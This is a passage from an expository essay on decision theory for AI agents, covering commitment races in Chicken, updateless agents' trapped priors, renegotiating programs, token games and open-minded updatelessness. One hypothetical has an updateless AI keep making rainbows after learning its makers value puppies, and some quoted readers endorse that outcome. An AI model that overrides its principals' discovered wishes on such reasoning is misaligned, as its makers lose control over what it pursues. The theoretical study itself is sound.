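| Red dares | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

What Blue's program does when it meets an agent that is committed to daring is a mathematical fact, like a distant digit of pi. If Red has to choose its policy before it can run that program, it must rely on its original prior. If that prior gives Blue's yielding a probability of p, a commitment to dare is worth

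3p − 10(1 − p) = 13p − 10.

Yielding is worth 1, so Red does best to commit to daring if p is above 11/13, or about 0.85.

Suppose Red's original prior assigns probability 0.9 to Blue yielding. Red expects a payoff of 1.7 from daring and adopts that policy. Blue assigns 0.9 to Red yielding and does the same. They crash and lose 10 each. Their priors disagree even though both use the figure 0.9, because each agent's prior assigns it to the other agent yielding.

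A slightly more cautious agent would have avoided the crash. If it assigns probability 0.8 to the other agent yielding, it expects only 0.4 from daring, so it yields. Against Red, it gets 1 and Red gets 3. If a fraction x of the agents that Red meets also dare, Red averages 3 − 13x by daring, which is better than yielding as long as x is below 2/13.

### The incentive to commit before thinking

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a pressure that makes such crashes more likely. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how the present situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. If two of them play Chicken, the first to throw its steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other sees this and swerves.

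Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has found out about the other when it decides, not on clock time. Suppose Red plans to choose its policy on day 500. By then it will have worked out that Blue committed to daring on day 100, so it will yield. Red would do better to commit on day 50, before it can work out Blue's policy, and hope that Blue learns of this by day 100. Blue has the same reason to move its own choice to day 10, when the probability it assigns to "Red will yield" may still be a default.

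Thinking about the game can weaken an agent's position. Soto points out that an agent learns something about the other's likely strategy even from considering the basic incentives. An agent that fears being pushed into yielding may therefore stop thinking and commit at once, when its beliefs are least informed.

*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which both agents mean well. After thinking briefly about game theory, each rewrites itself to punish anyone who bullies it, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two agents' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain.

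Suppose Red and Blue have $100 to divide, and Red has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Red $33 and Blue $67, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If Red follows the Nash solution and Blue follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, each asks for what it considers fair, the claims add up to $117, and each punishes the other as a bully.

One objection is that capable agents would foresee such outcomes and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the agents would do better as a group if they learned more first, but each gains by committing early, so they may be less wise when they commit than they will be later. He also thinks the danger is greater for programs than for people, who seldom fight to the end over a threat. A program can bind itself by changing its code, and may have less reputation to protect. Kokotajlo is tentative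 about all of this and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

### Whether capable agents would find a way out

Soto argues that updateless agents with different priors may fail to coordinate. He calls early beliefs "trapped priors" if an agent keeps acting on them because they imply that it would do worse by letting its actions depend on further thought.

Red's prior can be a trap in this sense. Suppose Red considers another policy, which is to work out what Blue will do, dare if Blue will yield, and yield if Blue will dare. If Blue behaves as it would have anyway, this is worth

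0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

But Blue may dare because it foresees that Red will back down, in which case Red gets 1. If Red gives this a probability of s, the policy is worth 2.8 − 1.8s, which is more than the 1.7 from simply daring only if s is below 11/18, or about 0.61. A Red that starts with s at 0.5 will do the calculation and avoid the crash. A Red that starts at 0.7 will commit to daring, and it won't change its policy even if it later proves that Blue will dare too.

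Yudkowsky is more hopeful about capable agents. He granted to Soto that one agent might punish another for learning something, but added that the punisher should lose by doing so. In Chicken, though, an agent that dares against a learner who will back down gets 3 and loses nothing. Yudkowsky's remark therefore applies only if the learner's policy makes daring unprofitable.

One of Soto's readers suggested a policy that does this. If Blue finds that Red has committed to daring, Blue dares with just enough probability that Red would have done better by agreeing to something fair, such as a coin toss to decide who yields. The toss is worth 2 to each of them. If Blue dares with probability q, Red's commitment is worth 3 − 13q, which is below 2 when q is above 1/13. At q = 0.1, Red gets 1.7.

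This deters an agent that foresees the policy. If Red committed early because it expected Blue to yield, the policy comes too late to deter it, and Blue expects −0.1 from following the policy instead of 1 from yielding. Soto doubted that Blue would then have a reason to follow the policy unless it cared about fairness for its own sake. He also saw no guarantee that Red would accept Blue's idea of fairness instead of punishing Blue for it.

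Soto also questions whether greater ability would help. Beating a human at Go gets easier as an agent improves, but beating a copy of itself doesn't, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks bargaining is like playing against the copy. More capable agents find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share, and concluding that the first ability grows faster takes a further assumption. His argument removes the simplest reason to expect that capable agents won't crash, but it doesn't show that they will.

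Yudkowsky has since granted, in a discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, that he doesn't know how to solve a basic structural problem here, and that he had been describing properties a solution should have. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post of April 2025, first argued that an agent can resist another agent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the method could keep two slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into a disaster.

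### What the crash depends on

Red and Blue crash only if their priors differ, neither checks the other's program before committing, and neither can renegotiate once both have committed.

If the agents shared a prior, and each knew that the other ranked policies by it, Red couldn't assign probability 0.9 to Blue yielding, because Red would work out that Blue assigned the same probability to Red yielding and would therefore dare. The only consistent beliefs are that one particular agent dares and the other yields, or that each dares with probability 2/13, in which case they still crash about one time in 42.

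Agreeing on a coin toss beforehand would also prevent the crash. If each agent is 0.9 sure that the other will swerve, both accept the toss, since its expected payoff of 2 is more than the 1.7 they expect from daring. But at 0.95 each expects 2.35 from daring and refuses. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) start from the difficulty that neither player regards the coin toss as an improvement if each expects to dare while the other swerves. Asking the players about their beliefs may not help, since each gains by claiming to be sure that the other will swerve.

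Agents that can check each other's programs can make commitments that are conditional on those programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else. But they still have to pick the same program, and in Chicken they prefer different ones.

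*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that agents can fail to coordinate even if they read each other's code perfectly. Its example is about two assistants arranging a meeting, but the same problem arises in Chicken. Consider a program that yields to an opponent whose code is just "always dare", and dares against everything else. It exploits timid opponents and avoids crashing with stubborn ones, so Red may well think that Blue will use it. Suppose Red assigns probability 0.9 to this program and 0.1 to "always dare". Red's best choice is then "always dare", which is again worth 1.7. Blue reasons in the same way, so both choose "always dare" and crash.

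### Programs that renegotiate

The remedy that DiGiovanni and colleagues propose is to let the programs renegotiate a bad outcome before it happens. Each program contains a default program, such as "always dare", and the two proceed as follows:

1. Each checks whether the other can renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
2. Each works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. If both would be better off with some other outcome, and both programs name the same one, they play it.
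4. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every player at least as well off as before, whatever they would have done otherwise. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann. In their version, called a surrogate goal, an agent makes itself care about something it has no other reason to value, so that anyone who wants to threaten it can threaten that thing instead. The threat is as effective as before, but carrying it out does less damage.

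Suppose Red keeps "always dare" as its default and proposes that they both yield if they would otherwise crash. If Blue proposes the same, Red's expected payoff rises from 1.7 to 2.8, because the one-in-ten chance of a crash now brings 1 instead of −10. Red doesn't have to give up its belief that Blue will yield. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players who maximise expected payoff by their own beliefs always do at least as well by adding renegotiation to their programs, however much their beliefs differ. The proof assumes each player is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

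The players still have to propose the same improvement, but Red and Blue might each propose that only the other yield. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on the other's program. A fixed rule then picks an outcome that is in both sets.

In Chicken, Red can safely accept any outcome in which Blue gets exactly 1 and Red gets at least 1. These outcomes include Red's favourite, in which Red gets 3. Because Blue gets 1 in all of them, Blue has no reason to hold out for more. Blue likewise accepts any outcome in which Red gets exactly 1 and Blue gets at least 1. The only outcome both accept is the one in which both yield and each gets 1. If Red also accepted a coin toss worth 2 to each, Blue could get the toss by refusing Red's favourite, so Red may prefer not to accept the toss.

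In general, the procedure guarantees each player the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. In Chicken this payoff is 1, and players can't always be sure of getting more. Two agents that crash by default end up with 1 each when they could have averaged 2, but without renegotiation they would each have lost 10.

### When the safety net changes the game

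The assumption about punishment matters because renegotiation can change what the agents do by default. Suppose Red holds 0.9 and Blue holds 0.8. Without renegotiation, Red dares, Blue yields, and Red gets 3. If renegotiation after a crash gives each agent 1, Blue loses nothing by daring, so it dares, and Red gets 1 instead of 3.

Red can allow for this when it chooses its policy. Let t be the probability that Blue would have yielded to Red's default but dares because Red will renegotiate. Red's expected payoff is then 2.8 − 2t, which exceeds 1.7 as long as t is below 0.55. Whether an updateless agent would choose the remedy thus depends on another early belief about the other agent's program. If Red never renegotiates, it may never test that belief, just as the sceptical reasoner never made the offer that would have tested its own.

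In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study agreements that don't require reading the other agent's code. Players make promises, and anyone watching the game can tell if one is broken. For example, players can promise not to use certain actions, or agree to play a token game, in which they announce moves and binding promises determine what they actually do for each combination of announcements.

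Each player's payoffs in the token game should be the same as in the original, except that they may be rescaled by a positive factor and shifted by a fixed amount. Players then have the same incentives as before and no reason to become bolder, so their beliefs about the original game should carry over. If every outcome is also at least as good for everyone as in the original game, and some are better, they can all accept the token game without agreeing on who would have yielded.

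The 2026 paper gives an example using a variant of Chicken. A crash costs each player 9, a lone darer gets 5 while the other gets 1, and both get 3 if both swerve. The second player also has a move called Concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose it, because swerving is always better for them, but it produces the highest total payoff, 8. If the first player announces daring and the second announces swerving, the second actually concedes and the first gives the second 3 of its 8, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both announce daring, a lottery chooses between a real crash and both swerving, so each expects −2 instead of −9.

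Each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5 in this token game. No player's payoff falls, and a player still prefers to dare only if it thinks the other will swerve with probability above 5/6. So two players who each give the other a 0.9 probability of swerving still both announce that they will dare, but each loses 2 on average.

Payments alone can't improve the game that Red and Blue play. When one dares and the other yields, their payoffs sum to 4, the highest possible total, so neither can gain there unless the other loses. Red's payoffs of 3 and 1 must therefore both stay the same. Because these two numbers differ, the only permitted rescaling that preserves both leaves all of Red's payoffs unchanged.

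Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by having Red and Blue sell a contract to an outsider. Red and Blue promise that one of them will always actually yield, whatever they announce, which gives them a total of 4. The contract pays its buyer the difference between 4 and the original total, so 24 if both announce daring and 2 if both announce yielding. Payments between Red and Blue then restore the original payoffs. A buyer who sees a 10% chance that both will announce daring, and otherwise expects exactly one of them to, will pay up to 2.40. At that price, Red and Blue each gain 1.20 whatever happens. If both announce daring, they still lose 8.80 each, but the money goes to the buyer and no cars collide.

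Such agreements exist for nearly every game that isn't purely competitive, assuming payoffs can be transferred like money. In experiments on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 moves, token games with payments offered improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the gains were larger. The players must still agree on which improvement to adopt, and payments tend to make this harder because the players can then haggle over how to divide the gains.

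The players also have to agree to the contract before the commitment race starts. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players make no other commitments before the sale, because they could otherwise raise the price by making crashes more likely. If Red rewrote itself on day 10 as a program that always dares, it can't accept a token game on day 500. An updateless Red that hadn't committed itself in this way could accept, provided its original prior gave some probability to such offers and didn't make it likely that Blue would exploit its willingness to accept them. If Red had never conceived of such agreements on day 10, its prior doesn't determine whether it should accept one. A proposal called open-minded updatelessness is meant to address this kind of gap.

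## Proposals that let an agent revise its starting point

According to the lock-in argument, an updateless agent replaces its original prior only if that prior already favoured the replacement. This is worst when the prior left something out. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin suggest letting the agent reopen its choice only in that case.

These proposals distinguish being unsure of a possibility from never having thought of it. A board game player who doesn't know that a certain rule exists gives it no probability at all, rather than a low one. When he discovers the rule halfway through the game, his awareness grows. Conditioning can't handle this change because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the prior already covers.

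An agent has open-minded priors if, whenever it becomes aware of new possibilities, it adopts the prior it now thinks it should have started with, over the larger set of possibilities. An open-mindedly updateless agent follows the policy that is best under this revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions. A closed-mindedly updateless agent ignores the new possibilities and keeps its original plan, which may stop making sense, for example if a newly discovered rule forbids the next move.

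### The crazy predictor

Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken. A predictor foresees Alice's policy and moves first, and Alice sees his move before she makes hers. She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that Alice will dare whatever he does, and dares if he foresees that she will give way. A crazy predictor always dares.

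Let p be the probability that the predictor is the crazy type. If Alice always dares, she crashes only with a crazy predictor, so her expected payoff is −10p. If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, both types dare and she gets −1. Always daring is better when p is below 1/10.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to daring because she expects the predictor to swerve, but he dares. She then realizes that he may be crazy. A closed-minded Alice dares anyway, while an open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given the crazy type before the game. If her answer is one half, always daring has an expected payoff of −5, so she swerves.

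An ordinary updating agent would swerve whenever she saw the predictor dare, but open-minded Alice might not. If Alice decides that she should have given the crazy type a probability of only 2%, always daring is worth −0.2, which is better than −1, so she dares even after seeing the predictor dare.

The same procedure could help the agent with the fixed-rate prior, which refused to pay in the digit game whatever the earlier digits were. Suppose it had never thought of the claim that half of all digits are even. When it does, it rebuilds its prior, and if it gives the claim even 1% probability, it has the mixed prior and can respond to the earlier digits. But if the agent had considered the claim from the start and given it probability 0, its awareness doesn't grow and it keeps refusing. The two agents behave identically until the first one thinks of the claim, so the outcome depends on whether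 a missing hypothesis counts as unconsidered or rejected.

### What rationality requires of the rebuilt prior

Alice's decision depends on whether she gives the crazy type a probability above or below 10%, so a rule for choosing that probability would be useful. Pettigrew (2022) looks for one in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* by adapting the standard arguments for conditioning.

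The best-known candidate is reverse Bayesianism, which requires a person to keep the ratios between her probabilities for certain old possibilities. Pettigrew argues against it with the case of a friend, Jan, whose politics you know nothing about. You give one third each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. Then you learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions one quarter, because you would have done so had you known of all four from the start. An open-minded prior requires this reasoning, but it violates reverse Bayesianism because it makes "liberal" twice as probable as "conservative", though the two were equal before and you have learned nothing about Jan.

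Macé and colleagues point out that reverse Bayesianism, even where it holds, doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Pettigrew's other results don't determine this either. One argument for conditioning compares plans for responding to evidence by their expected payoff under the prior. Nobody can compare plans for awareness growth this way, because considering a particular new idea already means having it. So this argument permits any response to awareness growth.

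A second argument requires only that the prior be an average of the beliefs one might end up with, which allows a bizarre response to one new idea if an equally bizarre response to another balances it. A third way of extending the arguments yields Conservatism, the rule that a person keep her probabilities for everything she had already considered. Alice was certain that her predictor was normal, so under Conservatism she would give the crazy type probability 0 and dare. Pettigrew finds Conservatism too strict and concludes that rationality constrains responses to awareness growth much less than it constrains responses to evidence.

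de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, offers a way to keep more of the ordinary theory. On this view, a person whose awareness grows learns to make finer distinctions among possibilities that her beliefs already covered. Someone who has heard only of novels and poems can give some probability to a gift-wrapped book being neither, and she divides this remainder when she first hears of short stories. Philosophers call "something else" a catch-all proposition.

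A catch-all would limit Alice's revision if she kept its total probability fixed when dividing it among new hypotheses. Had she reserved 5% for predictors she hadn't thought of, the crazy type could get at most 5%, and she would keep daring. Had she reserved 30% and then given half of it to the crazy type, she would swerve. Critics object that nobody has a principled way to decide how much to reserve, and de Canson replies that this is no reason to give up catch-alls. But an agent would set the size of the reserve in its original prior, so it would again be bound by an early guess.

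Alice also has trouble saying what she should have believed earlier, because she knows what has happened since. She thought of the crazy type only because a predictor dared. If she then splits her probability evenly between the types she can name, his daring has raised the crazy type's probability from nothing to one half, even though she is supposed to ignore it as evidence. The result also depends on how she lists the types. If she lists ten varieties of normal predictor, the crazy type gets 1/11 and she dares.

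### Other agents can prompt the revision

An open-minded agent can be manipulated in a way that a closed-minded one avoids. Suppose a normal predictor knows that Alice would assign probability one half to the crazy type as soon as she thought of it. He dares, and she thinks of the crazy type, swerves and gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have foreseen a crash and swerved, and she would have got 0.

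Macé and colleagues consider a rule under which Alice returns to her old policy whenever revising it would make her exploitable in this way. She would then always dare, and crash with every crazy predictor. They prefer to accept the exploitation. Under the rebuilt prior, always daring has an expected payoff of −5 and swerving has an expected payoff of −1. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and assigned them probability one half, she would have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited her too, so becoming aware late leaves her no worse off than being aware all along.

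This is a good answer if Alice's rebuilt prior is the one she would have formed without the predictor's influence, but he may be able to influence it. He can behave in ways that make her think of crazy types and do nothing to remind her of predictors who bluff. He would be misleading her with real possibilities, much as the troll misled a reasoner with true theorems. Agents could then race to act strangely before others had thought of such behaviour, which is another version of the commitment race.

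Macé and colleagues list three possible reasons for an open-minded agent to close its mind at some point. Open-mindedness may take more computation, it may lead the agent to beliefs or preferences that the agent doesn't now endorse, or others may respond differently to the agent than to one with a fixed policy. For example, other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment.

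### Theorems and new concepts

Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty to later work, so they don't say whether a new theorem counts as awareness growth. Suppose an agent whose policy is to pay in the digit game proves that the digit is odd. If the proof counts as awareness growth, and the agent thinks that its prior should have reflected the proof, the rebuilt prior gives "even" probability 0. The agent then refuses to pay and forfeits the expected $4.50. An agent that treated every theorem this way would be updating on mathematics.

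If being able to state a claim is enough for awareness, the proposal is useless for mathematics. An agent that can state claims of arithmetic can already state that a given digit is even, or that a given program will dare against the agent's own. A logical inductor puts a price on all such sentences from the first day. Nothing in arithmetic would therefore ever make the agent more aware. The Red that committed to daring on day 10 would have no reason to reconsider when it discovered token games, because its language always included sentences about programs that play them.

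De Canson's orthodox Bayesians reach the same result more directly. They treat all necessary truths as a single trivial proposition, to which everyone gives probability 1 from the outset, so finer distinctions among possibilities can never separate one theorem from another. But such a reasoner has no use for a logical prior, and de Canson sets aside readers who, like Hacking, reject certainty about all logical truths.

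A middle course would be to treat thinking of a sentence as awareness growth and proving it as ordinary learning. Under this rule, the agent in the digit game keeps paying, because it had considered the digit's parity before proving anything. Red may reconsider when token games first occur to it, even if it could have expressed them all along. An inductor might be said to become aware of a sentence on the day a trader first trades in it, since until then the sentence's price is only a default.

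The middle course is hard to apply when a sentence and its proof arrive together, as when someone reads a theorem in a field that is new to her. She has to decide what probability she would have given the theorem if she had thought of it without the proof. For a digit of pi, other digits suggest an answer of about one half. For a surprising theorem about one particular program, she may have no comparable cases, and the proof may make the theorem look more obvious than it would have looked before. She needs a good logical prior to make this estimate, but the purpose of making it was to repair a bad one. Macé and colleagues would like agents to adopt better principles for setting logical priors as they discover them, but they aren't sure that such principles exist.

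### Demski's case for learning

Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that the trouble goes beyond possibilities an agent hasn't thought of. People who say an updateless agent does well in a decision problem usually assume that its prior describes the problem correctly. A real agent has to learn which problem it faces, and the updateless rule may prevent what it learns from having any effect.

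Demski's first example is Nesov's mugging repeated forever on a single coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100 every week. If it had landed heads, he would have paid you $10,000 for each week he predicted you would pay on tails. Every week looks like the first to an updateless agent, so it pays forever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth payment, and more so if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

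Several readers in the discussion of the essay did not share Demski's intuition about the example. One noted that the case is almost the same as a single mugging that asks for a recurring payment. This objection seems right, because the agent learns nothing about the coin when the offer is repeated. Demski admitted that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition, and said that his other example was better.

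In that example, the agent's prior gives some probability to Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act like an ordinary updating agent. Suppose Lizard World has a probability of one in a thousand and the lizards pay $5,000. Refusing to pay in the digit game on Earth then adds $5 to the agent's expected payoff, while paying adds a little under $4.50. The updateless agent therefore refuses, even after it is certain that it lives on Earth, when an updating agent would no longer give Lizard World any weight.

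One reader objected that a broad prior should contain as many worlds that punish a given behaviour as worlds that reward it, so that their influence cancels out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, and revised his claim to say that an agent with a broad prior not designed with this in mind will often be influenced more by worlds it isn't in than by what it knows about its own. This seems fair, since nobody has shown that the influences cancel, and the remainder only has to exceed the few dollars at stake in a game to change the agent's choice.

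Demski offers a condition, Eventual Learning, under which such influences fade. As in policy selection, the agent on day t follows the updateless rule using its beliefs from an earlier day f(t), where f grows without limit. Demski now presents the delay as a way to learn, as well as a way to time commitments correctly. If f(t) is the square root of t, an agent that faces the digit game every day and proves on day 1,000 that the digit is odd stops paying on day one million. Lizard World stops influencing the agent after a similar delay.

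Every commitment then eventually expires, including the good ones. By its early beliefs, the agent loses an expected $4.50 a day from day one million onwards, so the lock-in argument applies, and the agent would cancel the schedule if it could. Demski raises this objection in the essay through an imaginary critic. He replies that no theorem showed that updateless agents do not modify themselves, and that an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance. Demski and colleagues have since proved such theorems under strong assumptions, which weakens his first point. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

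He argues more generally that a reason that looks good according to a prior is good only if the prior itself is good. He imagines people who are building an AI to act on human beliefs and have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates. Relying on one of them would lead to disaster, and the AI will be able to find out which is right. The people would clearly want it to act on what it finds. He argues that people in general are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

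One reader asked why this requires a new approach. Suppose one of two envelopes holds $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation determines which is which. An ordinary updateless agent does the calculation if it has time and leaves both envelopes alone if it doesn't. Another reader objected that nobody can tell in general which updates are safe, because some predictor might punish an agent for changing its mind about which prior it endorses, just as the predictor in the digit game in effect punishes the agent for acting on its calculation. Demski answered that he was willing to assume this possibility away to get clean results, provided the resulting rule also handled it fairly sensibly.

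LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, now defines the term more broadly, as any approach that allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

The 2024 essay also suggests treating the choice of policy as a bargain. Suppose the predictor will visit you five times about the same coin toss, and you start with $500. You maximise the product of your final wealth after heads and your final wealth after tails, rather than your expected winnings. If you agree to pay twice, you end with $20,500 after heads or $300 after tails, and the product is 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying five times gives 0 because you have nothing left after tails. So you pay twice and then refuse, which neither an updating nor an updateless agent would do.

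Demski turned this into a definite proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025). He answers the envelope objection with a case in which an updateless AI doesn't act on what it learns. Its makers are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and the AI will find out which. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and one full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The expected value is 95 if the AI follows the evidence and 50 if it makes rainbows regardless, so with these values the updateless AI learns.

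If each possible set of values also covers what the AI would have made in the other case, someone who values rainbows counts the rainbows in both cases. Making rainbows regardless is then worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, and following the evidence is still worth 95, so the AI makes rainbows even after it discovers that its makers want puppies.

One reader thought this was the right answer, since neither set of values gives more weight to the case that is real and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed, provided the even odds fully describe what the makers want. He argued that if the makers have definite values but don't know them, they have reason to avoid a policy that may ignore those values entirely.

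His proposal treats each hypothesis as a party to a negotiation. If the parties reach no agreement, the agent does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it picks the policy that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that fallback. In the second rainbow case, no policy gives both parties more than following the evidence does, so the AI follows the evidence. The chosen policy is always the best one under some prior, so the agent remains updateless, but the weights in that prior come from the bargain and may differ from the agent's beliefs.

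In the digit game, the agent's choice depends on which hypotheses are the parties. Suppose one party is "the digit is even", the other is "the digit is odd", and the fallback is to refuse. Paying gains the first party $10 and costs the second $1, so they make no deal and the agent refuses. If the predictor offers a second game with the parities reversed, paying in both games gains each party $9, so the agent pays in both. But if the designer instead uses a single party, "half of all such digits are even", that party expects to gain $4.50 from paying in the first game alone, so the agent pays. The agent has the same probabilities in each case, divided into different hypotheses. Demski suggests weighting the parties by their probability so that the outcome depends less on this division.

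He also points out that the method fails if two parties want exactly opposite things. Neither can gain unless the other loses, so the product can't rise above 0, however much anyone else gains. With a very broad set of hypotheses, such conflicts would be common. He suggests requiring agreement only within some winning coalition but doesn't say how to choose it.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

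A simpler proposal is for the agent to stay updateless about what it observes but act on everything it calculates. One of Soto's readers defended this rule as the natural boundary, and a commenter on Demski's 2024 essay recommended something close to it, comparing the problem to that of irreversible mistakes. An agent careful enough to avoid such mistakes must rely on its prior, so it will miss some opportunities that it could have learned about only by trying.

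An agent that follows this rule still pays in Nesov's original mugging. In Chicken, it yields once it works out that its opponent will dare, whereas Red might knowingly crash. It never has to act on a belief it has since refuted. Soto's reader argued that the rule therefore never discourages clear thinking and that commitment races end reasonably under it.

Revising its starting point costs the agent $4.50 in the digit game, unless it commits itself beforehand. The reader accepted this, expecting such games to be rare. Soto replied that situations with the same structure may be common in bargaining. He also noted that the agent would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much, so it could choose badly.

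Soto had two further objections. The first is that no sharp line separates calculation from observation. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that truths of meaning and truths of fact form separate classes. His reader answered that an agent can simply update on whatever it calculates internally. This rule is usable but has odd results. Suppose that in the digit game the agent does no calculation and only hears from the predictor that the digit is odd. That counts as an observation, so the agent stays updateless and pays. If it then checks the digit itself, it refuses. An agent that foresaw this would throw away its calculator before the predictor made his forecast, and gain an expected $4.50 by doing so. The rule therefore ensures that the agent uses whatever thinking it does, but a predictor can still leave it worse off for thinking.

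The second objection is that other agents may not follow the rule. Soto said he would follow it if he were sure that everyone else would, but he considered this unlikely, since agents may start with very different priors and commit early. The game of Chicken between Red and Blue suggests how strong the temptation to commit is. Suppose that calculators, the agents who act on their calculations, settle on a coin toss with each other, worth 2 to each, and yield to anyone committed to daring. If a fraction x of agents are committed, the calculators average 2 − x and the committed agents average 3 − 13x. Commitment has the higher payoff as long as fewer than one agent in twelve has committed, so some committed agents would appear in a population of calculators.

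### What each proposal leaves fixed

All four proposals give up part of the agent's early beliefs and hold on to something else:

| Proposal | What the agent can revise | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded updatelessness | The list of possibilities and their probabilities, when a new one occurs to it | The principles for setting priors, and what counts as new |
| Eventual Learning | All its beliefs, after a delay | The function f, which sets the delay |
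| Bargaining between hypotheses | The weight each hypothesis has in its decisions | The division into hypotheses, the fallback and the bargaining rule |
| Updating on computations only | Beliefs that calculation can change | The prior over observations, and the line between observing and calculating |

The first entry in the last column is the least settled. In the discussion of Demski's essay, one of the three who proposed open-minded updatelessness said that the agent could also revise its prior by "philosophy", meaning reflection on how to set priors. The fixed-rate agent could then repair its prior even if it had already considered and rejected the claim that half of all digits are even. But an agent that has just calculated an odd digit could persuade itself that its prior should have favoured "odd", and so get out of paying. The proposal would need a standard for which changes of principle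 are honest, and the agent would apply that standard using principles it already holds.

Of these proposals, Eventual Learning keeps the least of the agent's starting point, since any early belief that later evidence corrects sooner or later stops affecting the agent. Its designers still have to choose f, as in policy selection.

An agent that updates only on computations has the opposite problem. It can correct a bad first guess about pi by calculating, but no observations can replace its prior over what it will observe. If it had a fixed-rate prior about coins instead of digits, it would refuse every mugging at the digit game's stakes, even after a thousand such coins had come up heads half the time.
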